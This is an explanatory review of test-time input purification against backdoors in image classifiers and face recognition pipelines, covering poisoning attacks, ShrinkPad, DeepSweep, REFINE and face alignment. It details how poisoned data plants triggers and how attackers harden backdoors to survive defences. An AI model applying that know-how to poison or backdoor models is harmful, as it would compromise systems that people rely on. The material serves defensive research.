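# Input purification against backdoors in small-image classifiers and face recognition models

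## Backdoor triggers, input purification and how face recognition works

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in an image model during training. The model handles ordinary images about as well as a model without a backdoor, but it gives the attacker's chosen output when an image carries a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. One defence, input purification, alters each test image before it reaches the model so that a trigger stops working and the true content survives. This needs no access to the model's internals, which makes it attractive to anyone who rents a model or downloads one from a stranger.

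### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the method that most later attacks modify. Suppose an attacker starts with 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. The attacker copies 5,000 of them and pastes the same 3×3 grey square into the bottom right corner of each copy. The attacker then labels every copy "airplane" (the target label), whatever it shows, and mixes the copies into the training data.

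Someone then trains a network on the mixture in the usual way. Training pushes the network towards the given label on every example, and the square is the only thing the altered frogs and ships share that predicts "airplane". So the network learns to recognise frogs, but it also learns that the square means "airplane", and those nine pixels out of 1,024 are enough to override the rest of the picture.

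Testing the finished model on clean images will not expose the backdoor. Gu and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits using a single bright pixel as the trigger. Its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not receive the attacker's label. They also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and their backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In the digit networks, some first-layer filters appeared to respond to the trigger and little else. A purifier leaves such filters in place and tries to keep the trigger from activating them.

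An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the training set and can only add some images to it, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might. Adding about 50 poisoned images to a face model's training set of about 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%.

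### Patch, blended and warping triggers

The pasted square is a patch trigger. Write x for the clean image, t for the pattern, and m for a mask of the same size as the image, with 1 at every pixel the patch covers and 0 elsewhere. The triggered image is

x′ = m ⊙ t + (1 − m) ⊙ x

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Inside the patch the original content is gone, and outside it nothing has changed. A defender who finds the patch therefore knows that everything else in the image is sound.

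A blended trigger gives the defender no such comfort. Chen and colleagues mixed a whole pattern k, in one case a Hello Kitty cartoon and in another random noise, faintly into the photograph:

x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x

The blend ratio α lies between 0 and 1. With α at 0.2, each pixel is 80% original image and 20% pattern, so a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120. Chen and colleagues found that the attack succeeds more often as α rises. An attacker can therefore poison the training set with a faint pattern, which human inspectors are likely to miss, and use a stronger one to attack the trained model.

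The two formulas can be written as one. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) lets α take a different value at each pixel, so a patch is the case where α is 1 inside the square and 0 outside. Papers also use the names loosely. The "Blended" attack in one widely used comparison, discussed below, is a 15×15 block of faint noise in the lower right corner, closer in size to a patch than to a cartoon spread over a face.

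A warping trigger slightly distorts the image instead of adding a pattern. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) lays a coarse grid of control points over the image (4×4 in the experiments), gives each point a small random displacement, and interpolates smoothly between the points to get a displacement for every pixel. It then builds the triggered image by reading each pixel from its displaced position in the original. The attacker draws the displacements once and uses them for every image. The result looks like a faintly stretched copy of the original. People examining such images misjudged whether they were altered 28% of the time, compared with 7.4% for patches. Nguyen and Tran noticed that with ordinary training on warped images, networks tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping. They therefore added a second group of training images, with other random warps and correct labels,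 to force the network to respond only to the chosen distortion. The trigger is spread across the whole picture, with no added object to cut out.

Attackers of face models have also used wearable triggers, such as glasses or makeup, which fit the three types only roughly.

### What counts as purification

A purifier is a function ρ applied to the input of a fixed model f, so that the system computes f(ρ(x)) instead of f(x). Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) define the problem this way in *Mask and Restore*, and also assume that the defender does not know whether the image carries a trigger or whether the model has a backdoor. Li and colleagues define their defence in nearly the same terms, using a simple geometric transformation as ρ. One such transformation, ShrinkPad, shrinks the image and pads it back to its original size at a random offset.

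*SemPurify* (2026) divides black-box defences at test time into detection and purification. A detector decides whether an input looks suspicious, and if it does, the system refuses to answer. With purification, the system must answer every image correctly. *ODPure* (2026), which purifies images for object detectors, argues that purification is more practical because a defence that discards a triggered image also loses whatever the image was supposed to show.

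Repair is different again, because it changes f. The defender prunes neurons or retrains the network, usually with some clean labelled data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), lists detection and repair as separate goals for a defender. *BDFirewall* (2025) classifies defences by the access they need. White-box defences need the training data or the parameters, while black-box defences work on samples before they enter the model. Someone who can use a model only through a cloud service cannot repair it.

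The purifier ρ also acts on clean images, which presumably make up nearly all of a deployed system's inputs. Any slight damage it does to clean images therefore affects nearly every input, even if the system is never attacked.

### Three numbers, and why two are not enough

Researchers score purifiers with three percentages. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of trigger-free images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that it classifies as the attacker's target. Backdoored accuracy (BA), which some papers call poisoned accuracy, is the share of triggered images for which it predicts the true label.

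ASR and BA need not add up to 100%, since the model can also assign a triggered image to a third class. Suppose a model is given 100 triggered images, none of which belongs to the target class. Without a defence, it labels all 100 as the target, so ASR is 100% and BA is 0%. If every image is heavily blurred first, the model labels 11 as the target, 51 correctly and the other 38 as some other wrong class. ASR falls to 11%, but BA is only 51%, so the model still misclassifies 49 of the images.

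Those counts are rounded from results by Sun and colleagues, who strongly blurred images before passing them to a backdoored CIFAR-10 network. They measured an ASR of 10.7% and a BA of 51.1%, while CA fell from 92.8% to 52.5%. BA and CA were almost equal, which suggests that the blur had largely disabled the trigger and caused most of the remaining errors. A weaker blur did better on all three measures, with an ASR of 2.3%, a BA of 90.0% and a CA of 90.5%. In general, a BA far below CA after purification means that the trigger is still causing errors, while low values for both mean that the purifier is causing them.

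Abbasi and colleagues define ASR as a probability over the whole test set, which, read literally, includes images that already belong to the target class. With ten equal classes, a perfect model with no backdoor would then have an ASR of 10%. Sun and colleagues must have excluded such images, because their undefended network has an ASR of 99.9% and a BA of 0.1%, which would be impossible if the images were included. Because papers may differ in this way, a gap of a few points between their ASRs may mean very little.

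### The image sets

Four sources of images supply much of the evidence. The sizes below are those that Sun and colleagues used.

| Image set | Content | Image size | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | everyday objects and animals | 32×32 | 10 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 32×32 | 43 |
| ImageNet10, ImageNet50, ImageNet100 | photographs from the large ImageNet collection | 224×224 | 10, 50, 100 |
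| VGGFace2 (subset) | faces | 224×224 | 170 people |

The face images have 49 times as many pixels as the CIFAR-10 images, and that alone complicates any comparison between "simple images" and "faces". A 3×3 trigger covers 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image. The 15×15 icons that Sun and colleagues pasted on faces cover only about 0.4% of the image, although they contain 25 times as many pixels. A blur three pixels wide can badly smear the 3×3 trigger but barely change the icons. The ImageNet subsets are useful here because their images are the same size as the face images but are not images of faces.

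Experiments on face photographs do not always test face recognition. Nguyen and Tran used the CelebA collection, but their classifier sorted the pictures into eight groups by heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and smiling, and did not have to identify the people in them.

### From photograph to match

A working face recognition system is a chain of models, with the recogniser itself near the end. In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) built and attacked complete chains, and their version runs as follows.

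1. A detector takes the camera image, at 640×640 pixels, and returns a box around each face.
2. The same detector returns landmarks, which are the coordinates of five points on the face: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth.
3. An alignment step rotates, scales and shifts the face until the eyes sit at fixed places in a square crop, 30% and 70% of the way across and 33% of the way down. In a crop of 112×112 pixels that puts them about 45 pixels apart, for everybody.
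4. An antispoofing model checks that the camera is looking at a live person and not at a printed photograph or a screen.
5. A feature extractor turns the aligned crop into a face embedding, a vector of 512 numbers.
6. A matcher compares this embedding with one stored when the person enrolled, and accepts if the two are close enough.

For the comparison, systems commonly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

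cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The matcher accepts when the similarity reaches a threshold set by the operator.

Alignment reduces variation by placing the eyes at the same spot in every crop. The extractor trains on these aligned faces, so a purifier that shifts the crop afterwards can produce an image unlike its training data. Alignment also moves and resamples any trigger the person was wearing. When Le Roux and colleagues sent triggered faces through the chain to a backdoored antispoofing model, glasses and a wave pattern over the whole face still activated the backdoor. A patch with finely optimised pixels did not, and they think alignment probably damaged it.

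Much of the research on backdoors in face models skips this chain and tests a face classifier, a model that assigns each face to one of a fixed list of people. The VGGFace2 model of Sun and colleagues has 170 people on its list, and the main model that Chen and colleagues attacked has 1,283. Chen and colleagues also added a threshold, counting a prediction only when its probability exceeded 0.85. A verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person, usually someone who was not in the training data, and its model contains no such list. Le Roux and colleagues object that the fixed-list setting does not reflect modern face recognition, and they seem right.

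In a classifier, the backdoor's target label is a person on the list. In the main attack on face recognition that Le Roux and colleagues study, an accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, and afterwards anyone else who wears it matches the accomplice. For this attack, ASR is the share of pairs of different people, both wearing the trigger, that the system wrongly accepts as the same person.

Clean accuracy also has to be defined differently for a verification system, because the system can make two kinds of error and changing the threshold reduces one while increasing the other. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts, and the true accept rate is the share of same-person pairs that it accepts. Testers fix the FAR and report the true accept rate. The benchmark that Le Roux and colleagues assembled from 2,048 live faces has 2,088,960 different-person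 pairs and 7,168 same-person pairs. To hold FAR at 0.1%, testers raise the threshold until the system accepts only about 2,089 of the different-person pairs. If it still accepts 6,800 of the same-person pairs (an invented figure), the true accept rate is about 95%. Le Roux and colleagues report the complement, the false rejection rate, at FARs of 0.1% and 0.01%.

Verification is a harder test of a purifier than classifying faces among 170 people. A classifier stays correct as long as the right person still scores highest, even if the purifier blurs away much of the face. In verification, the similarity score must exceed a threshold set high enough to reject 999 of every 1,000 strangers, and a modest loss of detail could push many legitimate users below it. A good result on a face classifier is therefore evidence that a purifier works on faces, but weaker evidence that it would work in the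 systems that unlock phones and doors.

Does purification work on simple image sets and fail on faces, or does its success depend on the kind of purifier and the kind of trigger? Where face models lose more clean accuracy, how much of the loss comes from the faces themselves, and how much from alignment, image size and the purifier's effect on clean images?

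## Shrinking and padding on CIFAR-10

ShrinkPad moves everything in a test image, including any trigger, by a few pixels. Li and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 against three attacks with success rates between 96% and 100%, and it brought all three rates below 5%. It needs no training or clean images and takes almost no computing time.

### The algorithm

ShrinkPad has one setting, the shrinking size p. For an image of height H and width W:

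1. Resize the image from H×W to (H − p)×(W − p) by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its nearest old ones.
2. Draw two whole numbers a and b at random, each from 0 to p.
3. Add a rows of zeros (black pixels) above the image and p − a below it, then b columns of zeros to the left and p − b to the right. The result is H×W again.

With p = 4, a 32×32 image shrinks to 28×28, so every length falls to 28/32, or 0.875, of its original value. A 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner becomes about 2.6 pixels wide, and interpolation blends its edges into the neighbouring content. There are 5 × 5 = 25 possible offsets, and only a = b = 4 returns the patch to the corner. With a = b = 0, it lands four pixels too high and four too far left.

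Shrinking and padding can disable a trigger because the network learned the patch at one size and in one place. The same network can still recognize a displaced frog because it saw frogs in different positions during training. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, a longer account of the same work, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) explain that they padded each training image by four pixels, cut a random 32×32 crop from it, and only then stamped the trigger, so the patch always sat in the corner.

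Inserting the trigger after random cropping favours ShrinkPad. An attacker who can only add finished images to someone else's dataset has to stamp them first, so the victim's random cropping moves the patch along with the rest of the image. A backdoor trained on moving patches should be harder to disable by moving the patch. *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023) describes a software toolbox that lets researchers insert the trigger at any point in the sequence, and notes that most existing code inserts it at the end.

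### Changing the trigger's place and brightness

Before testing the defence, Li and colleagues measured how closely a trigger must match the one used in training. They backdoored two standard convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, with a 3×3 square of black and grey pixels, then stamped the square elsewhere on the test images. Moving it by two or three pixels cut ASR from 100% to below 50%. In the worked example above, 21 of the 25 offsets move the patch by at least two pixels along at least one axis.

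Li and colleagues then left the square in its corner and changed the brightness of its grey pixels, which had a value of 128 in training. Darker pixels made ASR fall sharply, but brighter ones made little difference. They do not claim to understand this relationship, but it resembles the earlier finding that an attacker can train on a faint blended pattern and attack with a stronger one.

Disturbing the pixels without changing the geometry works badly as a defence, even though the trigger's appearance matters. When Li and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 20 (on the 0–255 scale) to images entering the ResNet-34, CA fell from 94.1% to 36.4%, but the ASR of the patch stayed at 100%. Random changes of hue, contrast, brightness and saturation also left the ASR at 100%.

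### Results against three attacks

The main comparison uses three attacks, all with "deer" as the target label. BadNets uses the opaque 3×3 square. "Blended" uses the same square at 20% opacity, so it tests a faint patch rather than a pattern spread over the whole image. The Consistent attack adds a trigger only to pictures that already show deer, so every training label is correct. Its trigger is symmetrical and has 25% opacity.

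Besides ShrinkPad, Li and colleagues tested Flip, which mirrors the image left to right, and an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it. The number in ShrinkPad-2 and ShrinkPad-4 is the value of p. Each cell below gives CA / ASR in per cent, but Li and colleagues reported only ASR for ShrinkPad-2.

| Model and attack | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 | Autoencoder |
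|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, BadNets | 91.9 / 100 | 91.0 / 1.1 | – / 22.7 | 87.6 / 1.6 | 86.4 / 2.1 |
| VGG-19, Blended | 91.5 / 100 | 91.1 / 0.9 | – / 40.8 | 88.3 / 1.8 | 86.0 / 1.7 |
| VGG-19, Consistent | 91.3 / 95.6 | 90.5 / 95.7 | – / 67.1 | 87.5 / 3.7 | 85.4 / 2.3 |
| ResNet-34, BadNets | 94.1 / 100 | 93.6 / 0.8 | – / 14.9 | 91.4 / 1.5 | 87.5 / 2.7 |
| ResNet-34, Blended | 93.1 / 100 | 92.8 / 0.8 | – / 18.2 | 90.6 / 1.8 | 87.2 / 1.9 |
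| ResNet-34, Consistent | 93.1 / 98.7 | 92.3 / 98.8 | – / 24.2 | 89.9 / 4.8 | 88.4 / 2.1 |

Flip lowers CA by less than one point, since a mirrored image still shows the same object, and it moves a corner patch to the opposite side of the image. But mirroring leaves a symmetrical trigger unchanged, so Flip has no effect on the Consistent attack. ShrinkPad-4 works against all three attacks and lowers CA by 2.5 to 4.3 points, compared with 4.7 to 6.6 points for the autoencoder.

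The BadNets figures suggest that shrinking the patch matters as well as moving it. If the shrunken patch still worked whenever it returned to the corner, which happens at one offset in 25, ShrinkPad-4 would leave an ASR of at least 4%. The measured values are 1.6% and 1.5%. Under ShrinkPad-4, the VGG-19 misclassifies 12.4% of clean images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would label about 1.4% of non-deer images as deer even without an attack, so the attack has almost no measurable effect left. ShrinkPad-2 has only nine offsets and barely shrinks the patch, to 2.8 pixels, and much of the attack's effect remains.

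These tests include no BA figures, but indirect evidence suggests that BA was probably close to CA. Li and colleagues traced which internal channels contributed most to the network's prediction for 100 triggered images. After ShrinkPad, those channels closely matched the ones for the clean versions. The trigger patch also covers only nine pixels, which leaves nearly all of the image visible.

They also tried a trigger made from a universal adversarial perturbation, a noise-like pattern computed to mislead a network on almost any image. ShrinkPad-4 left an ASR of 12.4% on VGG-19 and 6.2% on ResNet-34, slightly worse than the autoencoder, while Flip left 3.6% and 0.7%. In later tests with a wider range of triggers, ShrinkPad was less reliable on CIFAR-10 than the original results suggest.

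### Training the backdoor to survive

ShrinkPad depends on the attacker having trained with a fixed trigger. In the same paper, Li and colleagues harden the attack by varying the trigger during training. Their attack stamps the trigger on a training image, randomly flips the whole image, then applies ShrinkPad with a random shrinking size of up to four pixels, drawing a new transformation each time the image is used. The patch therefore appears in many places and at several sizes, always with the label "deer", and the network learns to respond to all of them.

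In this test, they also applied the same transformations to the clean training images. Otherwise the network might have learned to classify any image with a black border as "deer", and ShrinkPad, which adds a black border to every image, would have set off the backdoor by itself.

The hardened BadNets attack had an ASR of 100% under Flip, ShrinkPad-2 and ShrinkPad-4 on both networks. Hardened Blended stayed between 98.7% and 100%. Hardened Consistent was a little weaker, at 86.3% to 98.7%. Even with no defence, it reached only 86.0% on VGG-19. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small number of poisoned images in that attack, from which the network has to learn many versions of the trigger.

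The hardened backdoor also works in photographs. Li and colleagues printed some triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. The hardened BadNets model labelled all of the photographs "deer", while the ordinary one gave none of them that label.

A defender can respond by shrinking images more than the attacker did. Li and colleagues found that ASR fell steeply once the defender's shrinking size exceeded the four pixels used in training. But the attacker can also train with a wider range, and for BadNets and Blended, ASR stayed near 100% as the range grew. Each extra pixel of shrinking lowers the defender's clean accuracy, so the attacker seems to have the advantage if they expect the defence.

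### Why a fixed model loses clean accuracy

At p = 4, the shrunken image fills 77% of the frame and the rest is black. Some of the lost accuracy comes from fine detail removed by interpolation, which no later change to the model can restore. The rest is lost because the objects, though still recognisable, are smaller than any in the network's training images.

In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) gradually increased the padding in ShrinkPad on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, and both clean accuracy and attack success rate fell. They also plotted the network's internal features for clean images of one class, and the centre of the cluster moved away from its original position as the transformation grew stronger. The network's decision boundaries are fixed after training, so images whose features move far enough are misclassified.

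There are two solutions, and both change more than the input. One is to train the model on transformed images, and the other is to change how the system interprets the model's outputs.

### Fine-tuning on transformed images

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) took the first route in *DeepSweep*. They started from 71 common image transformations and kept the six that lowered ASR the most while preserving at least 70% accuracy on each of three backdoored models. The six are an optical distortion, three versions of a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood), a random shrink-and-pad similar to ShrinkPad, and a random combination of shifting, rotating and scaling.

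The defender first applies all six transformations to 10,000 clean images and fine-tunes (continues training) the backdoored model on the results for five epochs, or passes through the data. At test time, each input goes through only three of the transformations before it reaches the fine-tuned model: two median filters and one that randomly shifts, rotates and scales the image.

Qiu and colleagues tested the stages separately. Two of the models below are CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with a nearly invisible perturbation as the trigger and one with a small visible pattern in the corner. The third is a face classifier for 83 celebrities from PubFig, whose trigger is a watermark across the whole picture. Cells again give CA / ASR in per cent.

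| Defence | CIFAR-10, invisible trigger | CIFAR-10, corner trigger | PubFig faces, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 / 98.5 | 89.5 / 99.0 | 96.0 / 100 |
| Six transformations, model unchanged | 61.0 / 42.0 | 64.5 / 13.5 | 40.0 / 36.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then the same six | 79.0 / 20.5 | 80.5 / 8.0 | 84.0 / 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then three | 81.0 / 18.0 | 82.5 / 8.0 | 91.0 / 1.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the six transformations lowered the face classifier's CA by 56 points, compared with 29 for the first CIFAR-10 model. Fine-tuning recovered 44 of those points with the same transformations in place. So most of the transformed faces still contained enough information to tell the 83 people apart, but the original model couldn't use it. In the finished defence, the face classifier loses less accuracy than either CIFAR-10 model.

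There are reasons for caution. Each percentage comes from 200 images, so a CA near 80% has a margin of error of about five points either way, and the two-point gaps between the last two rows on CIFAR-10 are too small to show a real difference. The networks also differ, ResNet-18 for the objects and VGG-16 for the faces. And 10,000 clean images is a lot to require when the PubFig training set has only 11,070.

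Fine-tuning without transforming the test images is unreliable. On the same face dataset, it cut the watermark's ASR to zero but left a square trigger's ASR at 100%. Across all eight attacks in the study, the full defence lowered average ASR from 95.4% to 5.3% and average CA from 90.7% to 83.1%.

On the same face dataset, with the model unchanged, ShrinkPad-4 lowered CA by at most 1.5 points. It cut the ASR to 1.5% for the square trigger but left it at 99.5% for the watermark.

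Qiu and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains on their transformations, though they think the defence's randomness would make such an attack difficult. The hardened BadNets attack worked well despite random flips and offsets, so randomness alone seems a weak protection, although the fine-tuning might still help.

### Remapping the outputs

Chen, Shao and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and argue that the problem is its fixed outputs. A purifier has to change a triggered image enough to break the trigger, but the same model must still classify a clean image of a frog as "frog" after purification. If the system no longer required that output, the purifier could change images much more drastically.

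The REFINE defence passes an image through a trainable image-to-image network (a U-Net), then through the unchanged backdoored model, and finally applies a fixed random shuffle that changes every output label. If the shuffle maps "truck" to "frog", the U-Net has to learn to turn pictures of frogs into images that the model classifies as "truck". Small edits are not enough for this, so the U-Net has to rebuild the image, which is intended to destroy the trigger.

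The defender needs clean images for this but not their labels, because the backdoored model's predictions can serve as labels. Training minimises the usual classification error after the shuffle plus a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls transformed images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

Chen, Shao and colleagues support the argument with a theorem. Let F(x) be the model's vector of probabilities over K classes, and x̃ the image after preprocessing. Then, they claim,

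E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖₂ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃)

Here μ and μ̃ are the distributions of the model's internal features before and after preprocessing. W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that the mass of the first distribution must move to turn it into the second. α is the largest ratio of the density of x̃ given x to its overall density. They conclude that a defence that leaves features unchanged can hardly change the model's answers, including those for triggered images.

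The inequality cannot be right as stated. A preprocessing step that replaces each image with a random one from the same collection is a counterexample. The distribution of features stays the same, so W₁ is 0, and α is 1. The right-hand side is therefore 0, which implies that no prediction ever changes, but a ten-class model would change about nine in ten. The informal argument may still be sound, but its support has to come from the experiments.

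REFINE's results look strong. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it held ASR below 2% for all seven attacks tested, including a Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image, WaNet's warping, and an attack that uses rotation as the trigger. CA fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. In the same tests, ShrinkPad left ASRs between 6% and 100%. On 50 classes of ImageNet, REFINE's highest ASR was 2.7%. CA rose there for only three of the seven attacks and fell by 4.5 points for one, although the paper reports that it improved.

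Chen, Shao and colleagues also trained the U-Net without the shuffle. CA stayed high, but ASR was between 63% and 99.5% for six of the seven attacks. With the shuffle, ASR fell below 2% for all seven. They take this as evidence that the fixed outputs caused the high ASR.

The shuffle can also lower ASR without restoring the true label. Suppose the target label is "airplane" and the shuffle maps "airplane" to "dog". If a trigger on a frog image gets through the U-Net and activates the backdoor, the model outputs "airplane" and the system reports "dog". ASR counts this as a failed attack even though the label is still wrong, and the results don't include BA, which would show the difference. (The paper uses "BA" for benign accuracy, which is CA here.) The tests therefore show that an attacker can no longer choose the output, but not how often triggered images get their true label.

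REFINE withstood an attacker who knew the method. The attacker fine-tuned the backdoored model against a simulated REFINE with its own shuffle, but ASR under the real REFINE was still about 1%, presumably because the defender's shuffle was different. The attack also cut the backdoored model's own CA from 91.7% to 84.5%, which might make a buyer suspicious.

The defence requires much more than ShrinkPad does. Training took about 37 minutes on one graphics card, and processing 10,000 test images then took about six seconds. With a fifth of the CIFAR-10 data, CA was 83.9%, compared with 92.3% without a defence. Training the U-Net also requires access to the model's gradients. When only the model's confidence scores were available, Chen, Shao and colleagues trained a copy to imitate the model, then trained the U-Net using the copy. This kept ASR below 4% but lowered CA by 2.2 to 4.1 points.

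REFINE was not tested on faces. A defender could shuffle the identity labels in a face classifier in the same way, but a verification system has no labels to shuffle.

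## Shrinking and padding an aligned face

ShrinkPad could reduce clean accuracy much more for a face model than for a CIFAR-10 model, because aligned faces hardly vary in size or position. Objects such as frogs and trucks vary in both across the CIFAR-10 training images.

### One template for every face

Many face models use 112×112 crops and a template from InsightFace, an open-source face recognition project. A copy of the project's alignment code, *face align*, lists target coordinates for five landmarks, in pixels from the top left corner. The aligner fits a similarity transform (rotation, uniform scaling and a shift) that brings the detected landmarks close to these targets. The last two columns below show where ShrinkPad would put each landmark with a shrinking size p of 14.

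| Landmark | Template (x, y) | x after ShrinkPad-14 | y after ShrinkPad-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye in the image | 38.3, 51.7 | 33.5 to 47.5 | 45.2 to 59.2 |
| Right eye in the image | 73.5, 51.5 | 64.3 to 78.3 | 45.1 to 59.1 |
| Nose | 56.0, 71.7 | 49.0 to 63.0 | 62.8 to 76.8 |
| Left mouth corner | 41.5, 92.4 | 36.4 to 50.4 | 80.8 to 94.8 |
| Right mouth corner | 70.7, 92.2 | 61.9 to 75.9 | 80.7 to 94.7 |

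The crop shrinks from 112 to 98 pixels, the same 0.875 ratio as ShrinkPad-4 on a 32×32 image. The distance between the eyes falls from 35.2 to 30.8 pixels. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible offsets, and at the most extreme offsets an eye sits 9.2 pixels to one side of its template position, about a quarter of the normal distance between the eyes.

Templates also differ between systems. The aligner Le Roux and colleagues used puts the eyes about 45 pixels apart in a crop of this size, so a face aligned correctly for one model can be badly misaligned for another.

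Normalised training images have a similar effect outside face recognition. In *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition*, Kim, Su and colleagues (2024) trained a shallow vision transformer on the MNIST handwritten digits. It classified 98.1% of the ordinary test digits correctly, but 77.3% when the test digits were shifted, scaled and rotated.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and, in its standard form, adds a learned vector to each patch based on its position. With a grid of 14×14 patches on a 112×112 face, each patch is eight pixels wide. The left eye of an aligned face always falls in or very near the same patch, but ShrinkPad-14 can put it in any of six patches.

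### Measured losses from misalignment

Kim, Su and colleagues then trained transformers on aligned faces and tested them on the same photographs with and without alignment. The unaligned version was the detector's box around the face, resized to 112×112. On the IJB-C benchmark, the standard transformer's true accept rate at a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.01% fell from 92.2% with alignment to 21.6% without it. This drop occurred even though training had included random resized crops, an ordinary form of augmentation.

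They largely fixed the problem by giving the network the landmark positions. A transformer computes an attention score for each pair of patches i and j, which determines how much patch i draws on patch j. Their method, KP-RPE, adds an offset B to the score:

e(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ + B(i, j)) / √d

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors computed from the two patches, and d is their length. The network computes B from the position of patch i relative to the five landmarks and from the displacement between the two patches. If the face moves, the landmarks move with it, and B changes accordingly. With this addition, the true accept rate was 94.2% on aligned faces and 91.9% on unaligned ones. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), which describes a system for recognising distant people, uses KP-RPE because conventional face models rely on proper alignment.

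KP-RPE would help the model recognise a face that ShrinkPad has displaced, but the model may also respond to a displaced trigger, because a trigger stamped on the face moves with the landmarks and keeps its position relative to them. Nobody appears to have tested KP-RPE with ShrinkPad.

Convolutional networks also depend on alignment. In *Face Shape-Guided Deep Feature Alignment for Face Recognition Robust to Face Misalignment*, Kim, Yun and Ro (2022) enlarged the detector's box around each face before cropping, so the face came out smaller in the resized crop. They tested on LFW, a benchmark of 6,000 pairs of photographs on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. For the last column, they moved each side of the box outwards by a different random amount. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

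| Model | Its usual alignment | Box 1.5 times as wide | Box twice as wide | Random box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 99.1 | 86.8 | 79.6 | 56.9 |
| CosFace | 99.5 | 97.3 | 93.4 | 64.6 |
| ArcFace | 99.7 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 64.1 |
| VGGFace2 model | 99.1 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 85.7 |
| Kim, Yun and Ro's model | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 97.5 |

ArcFace, one of the most widely used methods for training face embeddings, lost five points under the mildest change. That change is still larger than ShrinkPad-14, which is equivalent to widening the crop by a factor of 1.14, though ShrinkPad also adds a random shift. The enlarged boxes also lack landmark-based rotation correction. We therefore can't use these figures to estimate how much ShrinkPad would reduce performance, but they make a loss plausible even at modest settings.

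The VGGFace2 model lost only 0.1 points under the same change. Its developers had extended the box around each training face and taken random crops, while the other three public models relied mainly on mirroring for variety. But random crops were not enough for the largest displacements. When Kim, Yun and Ro trained their own network on random crops with an ordinary classification loss, it scored 84.0% on the random boxes. It reached 97.5% after they also trained it to reconstruct the aligned face and to match features computed using landmarks.

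Older results on misalignment are mixed. *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality* (2015) tested Fisherfaces, a method from before deep learning that compares statistical projections of aligned images. A sideways shift of three units in the normalised image raised its half total error rate, the average of the false accept and false rejection rates, from 0.08 to 0.39. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Learning Based Representation for Face Recognition* (2016) reports that deep features are robust to misalignment. In that test, the eye positions used for alignment were given random errors of up to 40% of the distance between the eyes, a range that covers the largest displacements in the ShrinkPad-14 example. But the task was to identify people from a set of 120, which is easier than verification at a low FAR.

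*FaceNet* (2015), an early embedding model from Google, needed only a tight crop around the face, and aligning faces with a similarity transform improved its results slightly. So embeddings can work without a template. The heavy losses seem to come from training on images aligned to one template and testing on images that don't match it, and the digits experiment suggests that an object model trained this way would do worse on such images too.

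### Before or after the aligner

A defender can run ShrinkPad on the camera image, before the system detects and aligns the face, or on the aligned crop. Running it on the camera image should have almost no effect on a trigger aimed at a later model, because the aligner reverses the change in the face's size and position.

Let q₁ to q₅ be the landmarks in the camera image, t₁ to t₅ the template coordinates, and T the similarity transform that minimises Σ‖T(qᵢ) − tᵢ‖². ShrinkPad moves a point x to S(x) = s·x + d, where s is the shrinking ratio and d the offset. If the detector finds the same landmarks in the new image, the aligner computes a new transform T′:

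T′ = argmin over R of Σ‖R(S(qᵢ)) − tᵢ‖² = T ∘ S⁻¹

T′(S(x)) = T(S⁻¹(S(x))) = T(x)

In the first line, R ranges over all similarity transforms, and ∘ means applying the transform on its right first. The second line means that every point, including those in the trigger, lands where it would have without ShrinkPad. If a face's eyes are 100 pixels apart in the camera image, ShrinkPad brings them to 87.5 pixels apart, and the aligner then brings them to 35.2, the same distance as without ShrinkPad.

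This is a derivation and not an experimental result, and it has four assumptions:

- The detector finds the same points on the face after shrinking. A small face near the limit of what it can detect may produce different landmarks.
- The image is square. ShrinkPad removes the same number of pixels from height and width, so with p = 135 a 1920×1080 image shrinks to 93% of its width but 87.5% of its height. The aligner cannot undo this change of proportions.
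- The face has enough pixels. Resizing twice blurs a small face slightly more than resizing once, and it does the same to the trigger.
- The trigger is in the camera image and does its work after alignment. A backdoor in the detector itself is a different case.

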